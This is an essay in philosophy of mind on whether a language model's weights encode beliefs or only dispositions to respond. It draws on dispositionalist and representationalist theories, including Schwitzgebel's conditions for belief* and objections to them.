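# Dispositional Theories of Belief and What Neural Network Weights Encode

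## Dispositions, representations and network weights

A large language model is an artificial neural network that produces text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. When a user asks one for the capital of France, it outputs "Paris". But the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" appears nowhere in the trained network, which consists of a very long list of numbers. Philosophers disagree about whether those numbers amount to knowledge that Paris is the capital of France or only a tendency to respond with the right word.

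The disagreement is partly about the network and partly about what it is to believe something. According to dispositional theories, believing that Paris is the capital of France is just having a certain pattern of tendencies to speak, act and react. Other philosophers hold that a believer must also have an internal representation of the fact. Philosophers were debating this about people and animals decades before anyone built a language model.

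### From the question to "Paris"

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, contrasts the network with an older kind of question-answering program that keeps a database of statements. If the database contains "Paris is the capital of France", a question about the French capital makes the program look up that statement, which then helps cause the answer "Paris". The answer can therefore be explained by pointing to the stored statement.

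A neural network has no such database. It consists of many simple units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a number called a weight. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by the weights on its connections, adds up the products, applies a fixed mathematical function to the sum and passes the result on (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). The values the units compute for a given input are called activations. They change with each input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

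Training fixes the weights, and for a language model it begins with next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given a stretch of text, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next:

P(next token | all the tokens before it)

An algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make the prediction more accurate. It repeats this over an enormous body of text, in which "Paris" very often follows words about the capital of France. After this first stage, the network continues text well but does not reliably respond to questions, so developers train it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its responses.

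When the network receives the question about France, it turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer revises these lists using the surrounding tokens. The network then computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer, without having retrieved a sentence at any point. "Paris" has by far the highest probability, and the software prints it.

The network might have come to represent facts about France because doing so helped it predict text about France. The task used to train a system need not fully describe what the system does, and in this case the later training had other aims as well. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that the network only predicts words and so cannot contain anything like a belief about France. Whether the network represents such facts depends on its trained weights and cannot be determined from the training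 task alone.

### Dispositions and what underlies them

A disposition is a tendency or capacity to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. The usual example is a fragile glass, which would shatter if someone struck it. Philosophers call the striking the stimulus and the shattering the manifestation. An object can have a disposition without ever manifesting it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) treats as the main puzzle about dispositions. A glass that sits untouched in a cupboard for fifty years is fragile the whole time. Similarly, a copy of a language model that nobody ever asks for the capital of France can still be disposed to output "Paris".

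The simplest definition, which Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all accepted in the middle of the twentieth century, uses an ordinary conditional:

An object is disposed to do M in conditions C if and only if it would do M if C were the case.

Critics have found counterexamples to defining a disposition by what a thing would do under given conditions. A glass in thick packing material would not break if someone struck it, yet most people would still call it fragile. The packing masks the disposition without removing it. Likewise, a person's silence is poor evidence of ignorance. A language model instructed earlier in a conversation to answer every question with a line of poetry may not produce "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, but it would be strange to conclude that the model had lost whatever it encoded about France.

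In other counterexamples, the stimulus would destroy the disposition. For example, a live electrical wire might be attached to a device that makes it dead the instant a conductor touches it. The wire is disposed to conduct, but it would not conduct if touched. David Lewis responded in 1997 with a longer definition. In slightly simplified form, an object is disposed to do M in conditions C if and only if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if C came about and the object kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause it to do M. As it stands, the definition does not deal with the packed glass. It matters here because it includes B, the property of the object that helps cause it to do M.

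Philosophers call the underlying structure that gives an object a disposition the disposition's categorical basis. For the glass, this is the bonds between its molecules, and for the network, it is the weights together with how the units are connected. An ordinary chatbot meets Lewis's requirement that the object keep the basis B, since answering a question doesn't change its weights.

Objects with different bases can share a disposition. Glasses and china cups are both fragile, and two language models with different numbers of layers and no weights in common can both be disposed to output "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. So a complete record of what a network would output for every possible question might still not show how it produces those outputs. Much of the dispute about belief is over whether a system's beliefs depend on that process.

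### Representation and belief

A representation is something that stands for something else, as a map stands for a city. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) concentrates on representations that have truth conditions, meaning that they are true if the world is one way and false if it is another. The sentence in the database is an easy case, because it would be false if France moved its capital to Lyon.

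States inside a network are harder to classify. A state may carry information about something without representing it. It carries information if an observer could use it to predict that thing. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), a state counts as a representation only if it also plays a causal role in the mechanisms that drive the system's behaviour. Without this condition, nearly any state would represent nearly anything, because almost everything correlates with almost everything else in some way.

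Philosophers of mind use "belief" to mean the attitude a person has when taking something to be true. It need not involve conviction or reflection, as with people's belief that they have heads. The object of a belief is a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "snow is white" and its German translation, "Schnee ist weiss", which express the same proposition. A person can also take other attitudes to a proposition, such as hoping that it is true or doubting it. Since a proposition is not tied to one wording, a network that answered one English question with "Paris", but every paraphrase and translation of it with nonsense, would be a poor candidate for believing anything about France.

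At any moment, a person isn't thinking about nearly everything they believe. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on belief gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. Her belief is occurrent while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath and thinks about how cute it is. When she is later thinking about something else, she still believes that birds are cute, but the belief is then dispositional, or "standing".

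The terms "dispositional belief" and "dispositional theory of belief" can be confused. Almost every philosopher accepts that people have dispositional beliefs, and many take such a belief to be a stored representation that becomes occurrent when the person brings it into working memory. A dispositional theory of belief is the much stronger claim that believing is nothing more than having the relevant dispositions. Both sides must explain Eve's belief about birds between sparrows.

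### Weights, activations and two kinds of belief

Goldstein and Levinstein apply this distinction to language models, suggesting that the weights store dispositional representations and that the activations a prompt produces are occurrent ones. On this view, the model would have a dispositional representation of the fact about Paris before anyone asks about France, and an occurrent one while it processes the question.

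Goldstein and Levinstein reply to an objection based on the work of the philosopher Grace Helton. Helton argues that a person has a belief only if they ought to revise it when faced with strong counter-evidence, and that nobody ought to do what they are unable to do. It follows that a believer must be able to revise its beliefs. But a language model's weights are frozen once training ends, so it seems unable to revise anything and, on Helton's premises, would have no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a model does adapt within a conversation. Examples and corrections in the prompt change its activations, and therefore its later outputs, without changing its weights. They conclude that if Helton is right, a frozen model could have occurrent beliefs but no dispositional ones. Its weights would hold representations that guide its outputs and inferences but never respond to evidence.

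This combination would be odd in a human, whose occurrent beliefs are normally standing beliefs that have come to mind. The oddity comes from Helton's condition, and a philosopher who rejects that condition can return to the simpler view that standing beliefs are in the weights and occurrent beliefs are in the activations.

Even the simpler picture rests on the assumption that the weights store representations, for which the evidence is less direct. Goldstein and Levinstein hypothesize that activations have truth conditions. Their main experimental example is Othello-GPT, a network that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Those researchers recovered the state of the board from the network's activations, and when they altered the activations, the predicted moves changed accordingly. This is good evidence that something in the activations represents the board,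 but it shows less about what the weights contain between games.

The comparison with human memory is also weaker here. If Eve's belief is a stored representation, then recalling it brings that representation into use. A network's weights determine which activations a given input will produce, but they do not themselves turn into activations. Saying that the fact about Paris is "stored in the weights" may therefore mean only that the weights are disposed to produce suitable activations, and then the right word, in response to a suitable question.

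### Ramsey's argument and the choice it poses

The philosopher William Ramsey raised this difficulty about an earlier generation of neural networks. Ramsey (2007), in *Tacit representation and its problems*, discusses the idea that a system's dispositions are closely linked to knowledge that the system represents "tacitly" rather than explicitly. His test for any supposed representation is whether calling it one explains something that would otherwise go unexplained. Grush (2008), reviewing *Representation Reconsidered*, the book that contains Ramsey's chapter, summarizes Ramsey's two reasons why tacit representation fails this test. Dispositions are everywhere, so representations would be too, and scientists could speak of dispositions instead of representations in these cases without losing any explanation. Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, collects some of Ramsey's illustrations: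 on such a loose standard, a copy machine knows how to collate papers, and a vase represents the fact that it will break if hit hard enough. By this argument, saying that the weights represent that Paris is the capital of France adds nothing to saying that they dispose the network to output "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France.

The argument is strong against anyone who infers a representation from correct answers alone, but weaker against someone who has found structure inside the network, because Ramsey accepts that some systems represent. He thinks a system does so when it uses an inner model of its subject matter to solve problems, much as a traveller uses a map, but that this happens mainly in classical, symbol-manipulating programs. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, doubts that restriction because researchers who work with neural networks also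 appeal to inner models to explain success. The later Othello experiments support Sprevak on this point, at least for activations.

Ramsey's argument nonetheless appears to leave two possibilities: either the weights contain something that represents Paris as the capital of France, in a sense that helps explain what the network does, or they merely dispose the network to respond correctly. In the first case, the network is a candidate for knowing the fact. In the second, talk of knowledge or belief looks figurative.

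Defenders of a dispositional theory of belief reject the choice between believing something and merely having dispositions, because on their theory, to believe something is to have the right pattern of dispositions. They still have to determine whether a network's dispositions form that pattern, which a single correct answer cannot show.

Three views of belief therefore lead to different conclusions about the network, or to the same conclusion for different reasons. On dispositionalism, as Schwitzgebel (2000) develops it in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, to believe something is to have certain dispositions to behave, to think and to have conscious experiences. Representationalists require an inner representation that has the content of the belief and plays the right causal role. A third, intermediate view draws on the philosopher Martin Davies's notion of tacit knowledge.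 This notion is more demanding than the tacit representation that Ramsey attacks, because it requires the many responses that fit the rule to have a common cause inside the system, although the system need not contain a written-out sentence or rule.

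## The view that believing is having a pattern of dispositions

### From Ryle to Marcus

Dispositionalism about belief owes most to Gilbert Ryle's book *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In Ryle's example, a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin says so without hesitation, objects when someone denies it and draws conclusions from it. The skater also moves cautiously, shudders, pictures accidents and warns other people on the ice. Ryle took believing to be a matter of being prone to do all of this. A glass manifests its fragility only by breaking, but a belief manifests in many ways, which makes it what Ryle called a "multi-track" disposition.

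Most readers have taken Ryle for a behaviourist, someone who thinks that talk about the mind is really talk about outward behaviour. Schwitzgebel thinks the skater passage is more ambiguous, because it mentions feelings and acts of imagination that nobody else could observe. Still, Ryle mostly emphasised behaviour, and critics attacked that emphasis.

Roderick Chisholm raised the best-known objection to this view in 1957. Someone who believes that it is raining will usually take an umbrella, but not if they enjoy getting wet or think the umbrella leaks. What a belief disposes a person to do therefore depends on their desires and other beliefs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this defeats any dispositionalist attempt to replace all talk of beliefs and desires with talk of behaviour, because the definition of a belief still has to mention desires and other beliefs.

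Robert Stalnaker's response was to define belief and desire together. Stalnaker (1984) favoured a "pragmatic" account of the mind over a "linguistic" one, which means that he started from what beliefs do for an agent who is trying to get something, and not from sentences. In paraphrase, his two definitions are:

A person desires P if they are disposed to do what would tend to bring P about, supposing that their beliefs were true.

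A person believes P if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires if P and their other beliefs were true.

Two people can both believe that it is raining and act differently. One wants to stay dry and takes an umbrella, while the other wants to get wet and leaves it at home. Each does what would satisfy their own desires if it were raining, so the definition correctly counts them as having the same belief. But no single action is enough to show what someone believes. Someone who leaves the umbrella at home may want to get wet and think it is raining, or want to stay dry and think it is sunny. To tell which, we would need to know more about what the person does and would do.

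The definition also implies that anyone who believes a proposition believes every other proposition that is true in exactly the same circumstances, because anything that would satisfy the person's desires if one were true would also satisfy them if the other were. So a person who believes that a box holds twelve eggs also believes that the number of eggs in it is the square root of 144, even if the person has never heard of square roots. Stalnaker accepted this consequence and tried to explain why it seems wrong. His definition also does not clearly apply to something that has no desires. Anyone who used it to credit a language model with beliefs would have to credit the model with desires too, or with something like them.

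Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed in 1990 that to believe P is to be disposed, in the right circumstances, to act as if P were the case. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes this as a single, very broad disposition, whereas Ryle's account used many. Saying P is only one way of acting as if P, so an animal without language could have beliefs. For the same reason, if a person says the ice is safe but walks all the way round the pond, it is doubtful that they believe it.

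Marcus's version still concerns action, and some people never act on what they believe. The encyclopedia's example is a resident of Moscow in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and takes care never to show it. A dispositionalist could reply that this person would speak up if the political climate changed. It is simpler to also count the person's private reactions, feeling disapproval and silently condemning the purges, as part of the belief. Philosophers who do this and give up trying to reduce the mind to behaviour are called liberal dispositionalists.

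### Schwitzgebel's account

Eric Schwitzgebel is the best-known liberal dispositionalist writing today. He published his account of belief in 2002 and extended it in 2013 to attitudes in general, including wanting, fearing and trusting. He defends it against representationalism in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, a 2026 chapter that he had drafted by 2023.

A dispositional stereotype is the cluster of dispositions that people are apt to associate with believing a given proposition. On this account, to believe P is to match the stereotype for P to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects. People don't need to have listed those dispositions beforehand. Hardly anyone has considered what it would be to believe that Ed's bowling ball is full of custard, but anyone can work out how such a believer would react to seeing Ed pick it up.

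Schwitzgebel sorts the dispositions into three kinds, which are behavioural, phenomenal and cognitive. Suppose Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge. He has behavioural dispositions to say so when asked, to go to the fridge when he wants a beer and to offer one to a thirsty guest. His phenomenal dispositions are dispositions to have conscious experiences. He would feel surprised if he opened the fridge and found no beer, and the words "there's beer in my fridge" might run through his head while he plans his evening. His cognitive dispositions are dispositions to enter other mental states. He is ready to conclude that there is beer in the house, or to drop his plan to stop at the shop. Some dispositions mix the kinds, such as Joe's disposition to search the shelves anxiously if the beer seems to have run out.

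No single disposition on the list is necessary or sufficient for the belief. Even inner assent is not sufficient, because people can feel it towards a sentence they do not understand. How closely a person's dispositions have to match the pattern depends on why someone is asking. Schwitzgebel imagines a child who has learned for a test that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but who is unsure whether the Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. A teacher predicting her score on a quiz about dates can say that she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620. A teacher who wants to know whether she understands the history would hesitate to say so, even though the child's state of mind is the same in both cases.

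Cognitive dispositions make the account look circular, since they explain one belief by mentioning other beliefs and intentions. In the original paper Schwitzgebel was untroubled by this. He wanted to say when a person has a particular belief, and was not trying to translate talk of the mind into other terms. More recently he has suggested that a philosopher could in principle remove the cognitive terms all at once, using a technique that David Lewis adapted from the mathematician Frank Ramsey. The philosopher first writes a single long statement of how beliefs, intentions and similar states lead to one another, to experiences and to behaviour:

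T(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

Each s names one of the states. The philosopher then replaces every name with a variable:

There are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ such that T(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The new statement refers only to behaviour, experience and a set of unnamed states that connect them. Joe's belief about the beer is whichever state has a particular place in that network.

All the dispositions in a stereotype hold only if all else is equal. If Joe is too stingy to offer his guest a beer, or even to admit that he has any, nobody would conclude that he has forgotten about it. Schwitzgebel compares the generalization that a river wears away the outer bank at a bend, which is a good one even though a frozen river doesn't. When a disposition fails to show for a reason such as stinginess or ice, Schwitzgebel calls the failure excused, and it doesn't count against the belief, just as packing material doesn't make a glass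 less fragile. But if Joe tells his guest there is no beer, and he is neither lying nor confused about the question, the failure is unexcused, and the natural conclusion is that he doesn't know the beer is there.

Excused failures seem to differ from unexcused ones in staying within narrow limits. Once the guest has gone home, Joe again acts as if there is beer in his fridge, whereas an unexcused denial suggests that he would deviate in many other situations too. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can turn this into an exact rule. Excuses must have some limit, since otherwise anyone could attribute any belief to anything, and he roughly suggests refusing an excuse when accepting it would make the attribution useless. That leaves a good deal to judgement, which will be harder to exercise for an unfamiliar system than for Joe, whose excuses everyone already understands.

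Schwitzgebel models his account of belief on personality traits. To be hot-tempered is to be disposed to flare up at small provocations, calm down slowly after a quarrel, and so on. A hot-tempered person's brain explains these dispositions, but the trait consists in having them. Anyone with the same dispositions would be just as hot-tempered, whatever was going on inside them.

### Superficialism and the case for it

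In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel describes his position as a form of superficialism, the view that facts about belief depend entirely on facts at the surface. Philosophers can differ about what the surface includes. Behaviourists include only outward behaviour, so they would have to count something made of solid balsa wood as a believer if it could always act and react as a believer does. Schwitzgebel also includes conscious experience and the cognitive states that link experience to behaviour, but he leaves out brain states and low-level mental architecture. On his view, an entity with no experiences would be at best a borderline believer, though he offers a weaker notion, belief*, for describing robots and language models without settling whether they are conscious.

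Schwitzgebel defends superficialism partly by appeal to intuition. He imagines an alien that sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees online. It recoils and exclaims a word it uses only for things it finds ugly. It would never buy a pair, except perhaps as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who would. Its feelings and inferences fit this pattern too, but its internal architecture is as different from a human's as possible. Schwitzgebel expects most people to agree that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous. Conversely, a being might have nearly the same architecture as ours and yet, in every situation, be happy to buy plaid dungarees and see others wear them. It would be odd to insist, on the basis of its architecture, that this being believes they are hideous.

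The alien example is a strong argument against identifying a belief with a type of human brain state, but a weaker one against most representationalists. They accept that different materials and mechanisms can carry the same representation, so they can agree that the alien has the belief and add that it must represent dungarees somehow. To challenge their view, the example would need an alien with all the right dispositions, including the dispositions to reason, but no representation of dungarees at all. It is less obvious that such an alien is possible, or that people have reliable intuitions about it.

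Schwitzgebel's pragmatic defence starts from why people care about belief. Someone might want to know what a friend thinks of plaid dungarees in order to choose her a birthday present. What matters is how she would act, feel and reason. Now suppose that two friends, Trina and Jordan, share all these dispositions but have different inner architectures, and that scholars reserve "belief" for Trina's state and call Jordan's "schmelief". People would soon want a third word for what the two have in common. Schwitzgebel suggests "lululief" and points out that it would be more useful than either of the others. It would also be the only one people could apply to a new acquaintance whose architecture they did not know. He concludes that lululief is what people meant by "belief" all along, or should have meant.

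The story of Trina and Jordan makes a good case that people should use "belief" for the shared pattern. It does less to show that they already do, and Schwitzgebel himself thinks that people talk about belief in conflicting ways, sometimes treating beliefs as hidden causes in storage. His argument is best read as a recommendation for making a loose concept more precise.

Some representationalists complain that superficialism is unscientific because it ignores the mechanisms that cognitive science studies. Schwitzgebel does not object to studying these mechanisms, but says that doing so will produce a science of humans or mammals. In his view, a general account of belief, which could apply to aliens or AI systems, should not depend on how human brains happen to work. Personality psychologists do respectable science about extraversion without first finding its mechanism.

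This seems to conflict with his earlier blog post, *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), where he said he would abandon dispositionalism on the day scientists could point to the structure that a person has if they believe, say, that their daughter is at school. If the argument about Trina and Jordan is sound, such a discovery should give him no reason to abandon it. The discovery would show what produces the pattern in humans, but Jordan would still have the pattern without the structure. The more recent argument supports dispositionalism whatever cognitive science finds, while the blog post supports it as a sensible policy while the science is unsettled.

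### In-between belief

Ben reads an email telling him that a bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He realizes at once that he will have to take another route. The next morning he drives towards the bridge as usual and remembers the email only when he sees the bridge. The day after that, he does the same. He also doesn't leave extra time for the longer journey, and he doesn't notice that his new route passes the dry cleaner's, so he persuades his wife to collect the dry cleaning.

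Schwitzgebel thinks that neither "yes" nor "no" is quite the right answer to whether Ben believes that the bridge is closed. Ben has part of the pattern, since he would say that the bridge is closed if someone asked him, but much of what he does and plans is typical of someone who thinks it is open. This is different from being unsure. A person who is 60 per cent confident that the bridge is closed would hesitate, or telephone to check, whereas Ben is fully confident whenever the subject comes up and drives the wrong way when it does not. According to Schwitzgebel, the most accurate description of Ben says which dispositions he has and which he lacks, and there is no further fact about what he really believes.

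Schwitzgebel originally presented such cases as a difficulty for representationalists, who seem committed to saying that a representation is either in Ben's head or not. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reply that a representation can be present without being used. Ben may have stored the news about the bridge but, half asleep, failed to access it and followed habit, or an older belief about the best way to work may still have guided him. Other representationalists could say that he keeps the two beliefs in separate stores. Moore and Botterill add that cases of in-between belief have different causes. Someone who can no longer recall an old friend's name, but would pick it out of a list, has trouble accessing it, while a man who feels sure of God in church but doubts in the seminar room may have two conflicting beliefs. A dispositionalist who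 describes both as partial matches to a stereotype leaves out this difference.

Moore and Botterill are right that representationalists can explain these cases, and that their explanations are more informative about why Ben turns the wrong way. But a dispositionalist can accept the whole account of storage and access as a description of the mechanism. The two sides still disagree about whether the stored item alone makes it true that Ben believes the bridge is closed. On this question Moore and Botterill are close to Schwitzgebel, because they too think there may be no clear answer to what a person really believes. Schwitzgebel conceded in 2008 that most representationalists require a representation to play a certain causal role, and that a representation can play such a role incompletely. In-between belief therefore counts more against the picture of beliefs as sentences in a box than against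 representationalism in general.

### A billion beliefs about beer

The number of things a person believes poses a more difficult problem for representationalists. Schwitzgebel raises this problem in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), an excerpt from his 2026 chapter. He argues against a strong form of representationalism, in the spirit of Jerry Fodor and Eric Mandelbaum, on which a person who believes P normally has a representation with exactly the content P somewhere in the mind.

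Cynthia believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. Presumably she also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on for every larger number. She would immediately agree with any of these claims and be astonished to find it false, yet she can hardly have a separate representation for each.

Large numbers are a cheap way to generate beliefs, but the problem remains without them. Cynthia can think of the beer as being in the kitchen, in the fridge or in the fridge door. She can think of it as Lucky Lager or as cheap beer, and as four bottles or at least three. These descriptions don't compete, since all of them can be true together. Schwitzgebel supposes that there are nine such variables, including location, brand, price, number and type of container, and that each has ten possible values. The number of combinations is

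10⁹ = 1,000,000,000

so Cynthia has about a billion beliefs about the beer. If she had stored even 1 per cent of them separately, that would be ten million representations for one minor fact about her kitchen. (Schwitzgebel raises a separate problem about which of them sends her to the fridge.)

Representationalists noticed the difficulty in the late 1970s and responded by distinguishing core beliefs from tacit ones. A core belief has its own stored representation, while a tacit belief has content that the person can quickly derive from what is stored. If Cynthia has stored only that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door, she can derive the rest with a little background knowledge, such as the fact that Lucky Lager is beer.

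Schwitzgebel objects that beliefs with their own representations, which were supposed to be the normal case, have now become rare. The distinction also makes too many things count as beliefs. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this rule can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. But most people who know the rule didn't believe this about 112 until they did the sum. They were only disposed to come to believe it. Worse, anything follows from a contradiction, so a person with two contradictory representations might tacitly believe everything.

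Dispositionalists also have to draw a line between believing something and being disposed to believe it, but they have the advantage of expecting that line to be blurred. Someone who has not yet worked out whether 112 is a multiple of 3 lacks much of the pattern of dispositions. They would not be surprised to see 112 on a list of multiples of 3, and they would pause before answering, whereas Cynthia would not pause over "fewer than 100 beers".

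Two representationalists, Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, think experiments could determine which contents a person has stored. Retrieving a stored representation should take less time than inferring something from it. So someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets, but not that there are fewer than 127, should agree with the first statement faster than with the second. Schwitzgebel allows that response times might be a start but doubts they could settle the matter. People take longer over sentences with harder wording, and many other things besides inference can affect how quickly they answer. He has the same doubt about looking for activity in brain regions associated with inference.

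His doubt is reasonable, but psychologists routinely face this kind of difficulty. An experimenter could tell one group of people that a box contains eight marbles and another group that it contains fewer than nine, then time both groups on the same sentences so that differences in wording cancel out. A group might still answer faster because it had recently heard the sentence, so one such experiment would not prove that its members had stored that content and no other. This limitation suggests that the distinction between core and tacit beliefs is hard to test, which is a weaker objection than saying it has no content. Still, representationalists rely on this distinction, and no one has yet found it.

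Response times would be less useful with a language model, because an ordinary model passes the text through the same series of layers to produce its next token whether the question is easy or hard. Researchers would need to examine the model's activations and weights to separate what it has stored from what it works out.

### Whether beliefs have stereotypes

Moore and Botterill's main objection to Schwitzgebel is that most beliefs have no dispositional stereotype for a believer to match. They develop Chisholm's point by arguing that a belief leads to action or feeling only in combination with a person's other mental states, and they call this the argument from interactive function. Most people who believed a cup contained hemlock would not drink it, but Socrates believed his did and drank it.

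Moore and Botterill suspect that Schwitzgebel's account looks plausible because of its examples. The belief that there is beer in the fridge goes with a common desire and familiar customs, so everyone can say what the believer will do. But the belief that it is 6.30 in the morning may lead one person to jump out of bed and another to pull up the duvet, and it will have other effects at an airport or on a battlefield. A list of its dispositions, relative to every desire and situation, would be endless. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena, by contrast, connects with no practical desire for most people, and Moore and Botterill can find little in its stereotype except a disposition to say so if one wants to be informative. They conclude that beliefs are unlike personality traits such as greed, which has a characteristic way of showing itself, because a belief is information and has no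 particular effect until it combines with other mental states.

The point about variety is less damaging than they suggest. Schwitzgebel's stereotypes already include dispositions that depend on desires, such as going to the fridge if one wants a beer, and he acknowledges that nobody could complete the list. He also counts unusual cases in his favour. Someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous might wear them to put off an unwelcome suitor, and being disposed to do so is part of finding them hideous. As for Napoleon, a believer would also be surprised to read that he died in Paris, would correct a friend who said so and would infer that he died on an island. This pattern is richer than one quiz answer, though nearly all of it consists of speech, thought and feeling.

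Moore and Botterill have a stronger point about what unifies such a list. People can say what someone who believes that it is 6.30 would do on a battlefield, even though they have never thought about it. They seem to work it out from the content of the belief and the believer's likely aims. If so, the content explains why these dispositions belong together, and it is natural to suppose that something inside the believer has that content and produces them. Moore and Botterill compare Schwitzgebel to someone who defines the distance between two places by how long the journey takes by various means of transport, when those times depend on the vehicle as well as the distance.

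Drawing on Stalnaker and Marcus, a dispositionalist can answer that the dispositions belong together because they would all serve the believer's aims if it were 6.30. This answer uses the proposition to pick out the pattern without requiring the believer to contain anything that expresses it. In *Lack of Attitude*, Crane and Farkas (2026) take a related view, although they reject both dispositionalism and representationalism. They propose that people who attribute a belief to someone are using a simplified model of that person's unconscious dispositions, not reporting a robust, lasting state. The dispositionalist's answer explains why observers group the dispositions as they do. It leaves open why so many dispositions that fit one proposition should occur together in the same person, which looks like a remarkable coincidence unless they have a common source.

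Schwitzgebel does not deny that the dispositions have a common source, only that this source is the belief. His own example of a stereotype, the striped, four-legged tiger, works against him here. Moore and Botterill observe that an albino tiger is still a tiger because it has an underlying nature that normally produces stripes, not because it matches the stereotype well enough. Beliefs might likewise have an underlying nature, with the pattern of dispositions only evidence of it, or they might be like a hot temper, which is nothing more than such a pattern. Schwitzgebel's arguments make the comparison with temper reasonable, particularly for anyone who wants a concept of belief that covers creatures of unknown construction. But they do not rule out the comparison with tigers, and a representationalist who could find the common source and show that its content explains the pattern would have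 a good reason to prefer that comparison.

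## The argument that a network's dispositions are enough for belief

*Are language models rational?* (2024) rejects as too simple one quick argument that language models have beliefs. According to the argument, a model can name the capital of France, so it knows that Paris is the capital. Knowledge is true, especially well-supported belief, so the model also believes that Paris is the capital. But anyone who doubts that the model has beliefs will also doubt that it knows anything.

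A dispositionalist can reach the same conclusion without assuming that the network knows anything:

1. To believe P is to have enough of the pattern of dispositions for believing P.
2. A network's weights, when a computer runs them in the usual way, give the network its dispositions to respond.
3. For some propositions, such as that Paris is the capital of France, these dispositions make up enough of the pattern.
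4. Therefore, the network believes those propositions.

If this argument works, having a belief is having certain dispositions, just as being hot-tempered is being disposed to lose one's temper. Nobody then has to choose between saying that the weights encode a belief and saying that they encode only dispositions. The weights would be the categorical basis of the belief. Knowledge may require more than true belief, but having only dispositions would not by itself prevent the network from knowing something.

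Representationalists deny step 1. Moore and Botterill hold that a belief produces the dispositions in combination with other mental states, so having the dispositions is not the same as having the belief. Philosophers who hold the intermediate view also deny it, because they require the dispositions to share a cause inside the system. *Are language models rational?* raises a different doubt. It grants that models represent the world but asks whether any of these representations are beliefs, since a mind can also represent things it merely imagines, as in a daydream, which unlike a belief is not defective for being false.

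Step 2 assumes that the weights help to produce the responses, which hardly anyone disputes, and also that the network is the thing that has the dispositions. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) points out that a bare model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot app. He thinks talk of belief becomes more appropriate as the system around the model becomes more sophisticated.

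One objection to step 3 is that the pattern includes conscious experience, which the network may lack. Another is that the network's answers change too easily. Schwitzgebel has done much to defend step 1, but he thinks a system without experiences could be at most an in-between believer. He therefore offers a separate test for belief*, which leaves out experience.

### Five conditions for belief*

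According to Schwitzgebel, a language model might believe* P if it meets five conditions, given here in paraphrase:

1. It consistently outputs P, or something similar, when someone asks about P directly.
2. It frequently outputs P when P is relevant to something else it is writing.
3. It rarely denies P, claims not to know about P, or denies something that obviously follows from P and its other beliefs*.
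4. When P and its other beliefs* obviously imply Q, and Q matters to the text it is about to produce, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes it easier to output Q later.
5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless the model receives new evidence against P.

Suppose P is that Paris is the capital of France. A good chatbot answers "Paris" however someone asks for the capital of France. If a user wants to visit the seat of the French government, it plans a trip to Paris. It almost never names Lyon or claims not to know. If a user mentions a friend who works in the French capital, it can suggest Paris restaurants where the two might meet. It keeps responding in these ways unless it learns, say, that the French government has moved. Schwitzgebel judges that models handle such common knowledge well enough for belief*.

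He contrasts this with a more obscure fact, that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. On 11 March 2025 he asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is in that position. It answered that the element was iron and that iron has atomic number 27. It then listed iron as number 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. At other times it gave a right or wrong answer without contradicting itself. So it did not give the right answer consistently, it denied the right answer within a single reply, and it changed its answer without new evidence. By these conditions, it believed* neither that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese nor that iron is.

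ChatGPT 4.5 was also inconsistent in its opinions. When Schwitzgebel asked it whether waffles are better than eggs, it sometimes preferred waffles, sometimes eggs, and sometimes declined to choose unless pressed. He concluded that the models of the time generally did not meet the conditions, except for widely shared facts.

Developers have since replaced the models in both examples several times, and a question about neighbouring elements is no longer hard for the leading models of late 2026. Finding the limits of what such a model believes* would require a more obscure fact. Those limits are unlikely to be sharp, because the conditions use words such as "frequently" and "rarely". Schwitzgebel regards this vagueness as an advantage, and recommends attributing a belief* whenever the attribution is good enough for the purpose at hand.

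### Why one correct answer is not enough

A toy that plays "Paris is the capital of France" whenever a child presses a button is disposed to produce a true sentence. It never denies that Paris is the capital, but only because it has no other sentence to play. It falls far short of meeting the five conditions together, since it cannot answer a question and would play the same sentence if the child asked about Spain. A program that printed "Paris" in response to one exact question would do slightly better, but would fail if someone reworded the question.

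A dispositionalist can respond to Ramsey's complaint that dispositions are everywhere by arguing that a belief requires a pattern of dispositions, which is harder to have. The pattern has to hold across many questions, tasks and inferences that nobody has listed in advance. A vase that would break if someone hit it has a disposition, but nothing like the pattern required for believing that it is fragile.

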